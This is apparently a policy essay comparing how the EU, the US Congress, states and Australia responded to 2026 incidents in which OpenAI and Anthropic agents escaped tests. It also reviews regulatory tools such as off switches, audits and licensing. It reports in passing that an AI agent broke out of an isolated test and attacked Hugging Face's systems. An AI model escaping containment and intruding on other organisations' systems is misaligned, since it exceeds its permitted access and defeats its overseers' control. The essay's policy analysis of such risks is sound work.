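The European Commission gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information about the summer's incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests on October 14. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

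On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had affected any organisation based in the EU.

The Commission may find that the Act does not cover the two companies' incidents. Lawyers were already disputing this in October, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Act exempts research and testing done before a model is put on the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to assess dangers that arise from a model's development. Officials could argue that a company whose agents escape from a test has not assessed those dangers properly. A court may eventually have to decide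 which provision prevails.

The gap comes from the Act's origins as a product safety law. Such laws assume that a product becomes dangerous to the public only once someone sells it, which is usually true of household appliances. American drug law had a similar weakness until the thalidomide scandal, after which Congress regulated drug trials as well as drug sales. SB 53, unlike the EU's Act, expressly covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally.

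The delay of more than four months between the disclosure and any formal European investigation may not have been too long. The US stock market regulator responded within weeks to the crash of May 2010, but it had decades of experience and already understood how its markets worked. The AI Office was using its powers for the first time, against companies that know far more about their models than it does.

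### Congress before and after the midterms

The incidents also alarmed Congress. Hale (2026) reported in *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* that by mid-September American lawmakers wanted to set limits on AI before the November elections. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found broader willingness to regulate but warned that the process might not be quick. Congress then went into recess for the campaign without passing a law on frontier AI. That month the White House and the industry agreed to an accord that was only "morally binding".

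In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and will take control in January 2027. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, mostly on jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to the newsletter Transformer, the issue decided few races outside some local contests. The result makes a strong AI law more likely, but it doesn't show that voters support any particular measure, such as a testing regime for frontier models.

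There are now several bills and proposals to choose from. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, lists the main ones:

- Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models.
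- Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy would require incident reports and have government-assigned testers check models before release or wide internal use. Developers would be liable for foreseeable injuries, and states could set stricter rules.
- Senator Mark Kelly would give technical and security agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires.

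An expert report for Governor Newsom proposes that California require developers to prove they can shut a model down, and let the state order a shutdown. The bill he vetoed in 2024 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He may have been right to want more evidence first, since no AI agent had then escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. But developers could have used the two years since then to build and test the controls.

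The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the new Congress as an opportunity for restraint. Any bill needs either the support of a president who prefers light regulation or two thirds of both houses to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) argues that this hurdle could stop members from passing the heavy-handed rules that many of them want. They would instead have to write a law that deals with the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Supporters of this view can cite the Delaney clause and the 23-year update of American rules on modified crops as examples of how long a bad or outdated rule can last.

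Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, thinks self-regulation has already failed. She argues that drugmakers, banks and aircraft manufacturers have to follow safety rules, while AI companies have been allowed to write their own. Her evidence includes a biosecurity expert's account of a chatbot telling him how to release a superbug, and lax security at the companies. She also doubts that Congress can simply hand the problem to an agency, because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. She therefore wants Congress to put specific duties and deadlines in the statute, with default rules that apply if an agency misses a deadline.

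Kornbluh compares the roughly $10 million a year the federal government spends on its AI testing centre with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends overseeing drugs. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the FDA oversees thousands of products from hundreds of companies, and only a few companies make frontier models. Even so, a regulator with $10 million could hardly hire enough specialists to check the developers' claims, because the developers can pay those specialists far more.

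Both sides want Congress to pass a law, and they disagree mainly about which mistake would be harder to undo. Londono worries that a rule will stay in force after it has stopped serving its purpose, while Kornbluh worries that a model will escape before any rule exists. The history of regulation supports Londono's worry more strongly, simply because bad rules have had decades to accumulate. The 2026 incidents make Kornbluh's worry more plausible than it was when SB 53 became law, though they do not show how likely a much worse escape is.

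### How each institution has kept pace so far

Keeping pace can mean acting early, preventing serious harm, correcting mistakes quickly or keeping the public's consent. It is too soon to judge anyone on prevention. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's law both applied when the agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither stopped them, but no one can tell how many other incidents they may have prevented. Five months is also a short time to respond. After the sulfanilamide deaths of autumn 1937, Congress took until the following June to pass a law, and people now remember that as fast.

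The European Union did best on acting early. It also corrected a large mistake when it added general-purpose models to its law while the law was still a draft, but it created a new problem by exempting research without making clear whether the exemption covers a test that goes wrong. It has done worse by the people its high-risk rules were meant to protect. They were promised those rules for 2026 and did not get to vote on the delay.

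Congress acted fairly quickly on intimate deepfakes but has done little else on AI. It has no rules for frontier AI that it could later correct, and judging by the polls, it is furthest from what its public wants. Voters have now replaced the majority in both houses, which is how a democracy is supposed to deal with a legislature that falls behind. Whether this works will depend on what the new members pass and the president signs.

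The states acted earlier than Congress and revised their approach faster. California went from a vetoed bill to a law in force in about 15 months, and its governor is already considering a stricter one. It is less clear that everyone affected has consented, because California's voters are in effect setting rules for companies whose products people use everywhere. The Senate's 99–1 vote suggests that most of the country's senators would still rather have state rules than none.

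Australia acted late but has been unusually candid about it. Within seven weeks of the public announcement, it had completed a review that criticised its own procedures. Its parliament has also published almost 100 pages of the officials' emails and text messages, so voters can see exactly who was slow. If the promised law arrives in 2027 with a deadline for reporting incidents and enough staff to enforce it, Australia will have learned from the breach without suffering much harm.

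The courts have been the slowest to act and have so far decided none of the main questions. They are still useful because they can apply existing law without waiting for a new statute. California could sue OpenAI under existing law within four months of the disclosure, while Australia was still working out whether anyone had broken a law.

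## Ways of making regulation faster, and their record

Governments can respond to a warning faster by relying on existing law, as California did against OpenAI. They have also tried several other methods. Most of these save time by letting someone other than the legislature decide, which reduces democratic control.

### Agencies that already have the power

The SEC, a standing agency, took five weeks to produce new trading rules after the stock market crash of May 6, 2010. Exchanges had to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% or more in the previous five minutes (SEC 2010). The rules initially covered only companies in the S&P 500 index and ran as a trial until December 10. Older safeguards that could halt the whole market had not been triggered during the crash.

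The exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that polices stockbrokers, proposed these rules, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published them for comment and approved them. In September, the SEC extended them to the roughly 1,000 companies in a broader index (SEC, 2010). ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012) reports that the agency later approved a replacement, which prevents trades outside a set price band instead of pausing trading after a sharp move. This better rule took about two years, compared with five weeks for the original.

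An agency that works this fast is hard for outsiders to check. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, calls this the "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need experts to regulate complex technology, but courts, Congress and the public struggle to understand the experts' decisions. American law has responded by making agencies keep records and give reasons. Caputo argues these requirements have piled up and now make government slower and harder to follow.

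American courts have also become less willing to let agencies stretch old powers to cover new problems. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* explains that since 2022 an agency has needed clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Since 2024 judges have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The institute therefore advises Congress to state explicitly that a new AI agency may resolve such ambiguities, though a court could still rule that Congress had delegated too much power.

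Presidents tend to improvise where no agency has clear powers. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. It was quick, but a private deal gives the public little idea of what standard a company had to meet.

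### Review dates and rules that expire

A rule written in a hurry is less dangerous if someone must review it later. American presidents from Jimmy Carter to Bill Clinton ordered agencies to review their old regulations, with few evident results. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, found a public account of the results of only one of these efforts, George H. W. Bush's in 1992. Even a senior adviser on Bush's regulatory reforms struggled to identify specific changes that followed.

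McCray and his colleagues examined 32 American initiatives for revising rules, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They looked for what they call planned adaptation, in which a government commits in advance to reviewing a rule and gathers new evidence for the review. Only five qualified. Another six were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any of these reviews had taken place. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where it had used a study to change one. The search was informal and may have missed some successes, but the EPA's overdue pesticide reviews fit the same pattern.

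The best of the five was the EPA's programme for air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the agency to review its health standards for common pollutants every five years. The EPA was often late, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued. But the reviews changed the standards, tightening some and relaxing others. Early rules on airborne particles targeted visible smoke. When studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the agency changed its standard to cover those under 10 micrometres across, and later those under 2.5. McCray and colleagues cite estimates implying that controlling particles accounts for about two thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation.

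Congress had also paid for ten years of research timed to inform the reviews of the particle standard. Without a scheduled review, researchers and funders have little reason to study a rule that looks settled. The EPA also partly separated the scientists who assessed the evidence from the officials who chose the standard, which made it harder to adjust the science to suit a decision.

An expiry clause goes further, because the rule ends unless legislators renew it. Dickinson and Frazier want any AI statute to work this way, so that its supporters must show it has reduced harm. They would also add "sunrise" clauses, which delay a law until the government has the staff and tests to enforce it.

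Expiry clauses have worked less well in practice than in theory. Congress let a ten-year ban on some semi-automatic weapons lapse in 2004. Two years later it made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act that had been due to expire. Both outcomes depended more on the balance of power in Congress than on any agreed evaluation. An expiry date favours whoever gains when legislators do nothing, which for an AI safety law would usually be the developers. Expiry dates suit small technical rules that an agency can renew, like the SEC's trial, better than protections against irreversible harm.

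A sunset clause can also protect regulation if it applies to a limit on regulators. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal from June that would have let federal law override state AI laws for three years. States would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted again. Sunrise clauses, which delay a law's start, give companies that dislike the law a reason to slow the preparations for it. The EU has already postponed its high-risk AI duties, partly because technical standards were not ready.

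### Supervised trials

More than 50 countries have set up regulatory sandboxes for finance, in which a company tests a product on a limited scale, under supervision and sometimes with relaxed rules. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) measured the effects of the British one. Because it opened to firms in stages, the researchers could separate the effect of entering from industry-wide changes. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents. Cornelli and colleagues attribute this to lower regulatory costs and to investors knowing more about the firms.

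These are benefits to companies and their investors. A firm can attract investment and survive even if its customers lose money, and investors may treat admission to a sandbox as an official endorsement. To judge safety, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses or errors among customers of similar firms inside and outside the sandbox. Extra investment might even make a firm slower to stop after bad news, which is Koh and Sanguanmoo's objection to subsidies in sandboxes.

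A sandbox could still work well for present harms. An employer could run hiring software alongside its human recruiters for six months and let a regulator compare who was rejected and why before the software made any decisions. A sandbox is a much weaker safeguard against loss of control, because the trial itself may be dangerous. The OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from an isolated test environment.

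Sandboxes also let officials relax rules for chosen companies, even though a legislature passed those rules for everyone. If officials published which rules they relaxed, for whom and with what results, voters would have some check on this, and other regulators could use the evidence.

### An FDA for AI

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the most popular model for checking AI before release. At a Senate hearing in 2023, Sam Altman proposed an agency that would license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests, including one of whether they could copy themselves, and outside experts would carry out audits. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) drew on the FDA's approach to recommend oversight of foundation models, the large models on which other companies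 build products. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation".

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) traces the FDA's power to its control over entry to the market, though it neither endorses nor rejects a new agency. Companies cannot sell a drug without evidence, so they have a strong reason to pay for trials, and over time those trials have improved understanding of how medicines work. AI developers face no such barrier, and the largest can treat fines as a business expense.

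The comparison works best for a finished product with a particular use. Software that decides which hospital patients to see first has a task, a group of patients and an outcome to measure. The general model it is built on might also write code and advise teenagers, and no trial could cover every use. The AI Now Institute suggests that the rules that protect the financial system from collapse may be a better guide for such models than drug law.

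Regulators would also struggle to agree on an endpoint, the result that counts as success. A painkiller should reduce pain, but a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent goal. The FDA can accept a drug's side effects because it knows roughly how much patients benefit. An AI regulator that measured only dangers could not tell when it was rejecting a valuable system.

A more serious problem for the longer-run risks is that drug approval applies when a company markets a medicine, but AI developers use their models internally before selling them, and some never sell them. The AI Now Institute points out that if building AI for internal use counted as entering the market, Walmart would be an AI company. But regulating only at the point of sale would be worse, because the agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during tests. For internal use, the Atomic Energy Commission's two-step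 reactor licences are a closer model than drug approval. A similar system for AI could require permission before a very large training run and again before internal use.

Premarket approval gives a few officials a great deal of power, and the companies they judge may gain influence over them. By one estimate from 2022, companies' fees pay for 65% of the FDA's work. An agency for frontier AI funded the same way would depend on perhaps a dozen developers, so each would have more leverage than a typical drugmaker. A general levy on computing or AI revenue would make the agency less dependent on those developers.

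### An IAEA for AI

In 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed an international inspectorate for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but software is easy to copy and hide, so many of the proposals Hatz reviews would have inspectors track advanced computer chips instead. Under one of them, "Chips for Peace", countries would regulate their own frontier developers, share AI's benefits, and restrict supplies to countries that refused to join.

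Counting chips can reveal where someone could train a very large model, but it shows little about what the model can do or whether anyone can control it. Inspectors would need access to developers' secrets to learn that. One study in Hatz's review, on nuclear safety cooperation, found that rivals needed a lot of trust to share complex safety technology, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The United States and China have little such trust.

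The original IAEA was also fairly slow. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it opened in 1957. Its inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared, and after the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme. The agency did not adopt a stronger model for inspections until 1997. An AI inspectorate could therefore be worth building for the longer-run risks even if it did not help in the next year or two. Voters would also have less influence over it than over a national agency, because other governments would have to agree to any change in its rules.

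### Audits and incident reports

A law passed early will contain guesses, but it can also make companies produce the information needed to correct them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as an attempt to do this. Developers choose and publish their own safety practices, and public bodies gather evidence on whether those practices work. For this to succeed, California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure developers report enough about serious incidents.

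Few regulators learn from mistakes as systematically as those in American aviation, which shows how much incident reports can achieve. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents, studies near misses, and keeps a database to find patterns that no single crash would reveal. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo doors had failed on a type of airliner and critics accused the government of resisting the board's advice. The board cannot make rules, but according to McCray and colleagues it has made well over 10,000 recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have adopted more than 80% of them. That rate measures the board's influence rather than lives saved, and it may be high partly because the board avoids recommending what nobody would accept.

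METR's report on the Hugging Face attack was similar, but it depended on OpenAI's cooperation. An AI investigation board would need the legal power to demand records and interview staff. It could also investigate present harms, such as wrongful arrests based on false facial recognition matches. No national rule requires American police to report false matches, which is one reason counts of these arrests rely on lawsuits and journalists.

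Audits look for problems before an incident. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts examine a developer's confidential records, security and internal use of AI as well as its public models. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, so they recommend automatic monitoring and findings that lapse when their assumptions no longer hold.

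Financial auditing shows the risk of letting auditors depend on fees from the companies they audit. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it for other work. In 2002, after Enron collapsed, Congress created a body to oversee auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

Governments are already demanding more AI oversight than there are qualified people to provide. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Illinois will soon require frontier developers to hire independent auditors, and that California will oversee organisations that verify AI risks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December a White House group gave developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors. A company can sign a contract in four weeks, but a thorough audit needs experts with access and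 time. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a government that cannot evaluate the documents it demands gets only the appearance of oversight. They cite federal environmental impact statements, which may cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, although little is known about their benefits.

### The proposals before Congress

Three bills on frontier AI now combine these devices. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would put government testers inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow, much like the adjustable caps in Koh and Sanguanmoo's models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety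 standards.

Kornbluh cites the 1984 hazardous waste law as a precedent for her automatic default rules. The law would automatically ban burying untreated waste if the EPA failed to write treatment standards. The agency finished the last main set in May 1990, the month it was due. The EPA has had no comparable pressure over its pesticide reviews. Kornbluh would also give an AI agency its own source of funds and let citizens sue to enforce the rules.

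Ramzanali and Lenhart think rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but would leave out too much. They want a new expert agency to handle safety testing, competition and data protection together, because AI companies depend on data, cloud computing and app stores that Congress never properly regulated. Such an agency would do more for people harmed by AI today, but it would probably take longer, since the EU's broad law moved more slowly than narrow ones elsewhere.

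The table gives a judgement of where each proposal would help most.

| Proposal | Main device | Present harms | Longer-run risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies | Somewhat, through liability | Strongly |
| MONITOR Act | Licence before release | Little | Strongly for released models |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation | Little | Somewhat |
| Kornbluh | Duties in statute, with automatic default rules | Somewhat, through lawsuits | Strongly |
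| Ramzanali and Lenhart | Broad expert agency | Strongly | Strongly, but later |
| Dickinson and Frazier | Existing law, with temporary statutes for gaps | Strongly where victims can sue | Little before an accident |

None of the three bills would do much to help someone police arrest after a false face match, because the software involved is not a frontier model. Incident reports and audits for police and hiring software need no new science or licensing agency, so Congress could still require them if it passed a frontier law first.

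### Who gains power when regulation speeds up

A common objection to faster regulation is that it takes power from legislatures and gives it to presidents, officials and companies. The informal deals of June 2026 support this objection, and so does the draft federal law that Anthropic circulated in Congress, which would have regulated Anthropic itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

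That summer Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body for AI modelled on FINRA, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress under the SEC's supervision. Exchanges could draft the 2010 trading rules quickly because they knew their own systems, but a public agency could have rejected the draft. An AI industry body with no agency above it would decide for itself how strictly to regulate its members.

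Acting slowly doesn't keep power in the legislature, however, because developers decide what to build and release until Congress acts, and voters have no say in that either. The objection is strongest against powers without clear limits, and the SAFE AI Act has a weakness of this kind. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If it became law in mid-2027, most of the testing regime that should inform those orders would not be in place until about the end of 2028. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, says the power is for serious and immediate danger. Congress could limit the power further by making each order public and letting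 it lapse after 60 days unless a court extended it.

Congress could also act faster. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats are debating how to act quickly in the new Congress, and that one senator wants a committee devoted to AI. Its members would need technical advice that doesn't come from AI companies. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* notes that Congress used to get such advice from its own Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office's 1983 report on lie detectors preceded the law restricting their use by employers. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995. Reviving it would help legislators write detailed rules themselves instead of leaving that to others.
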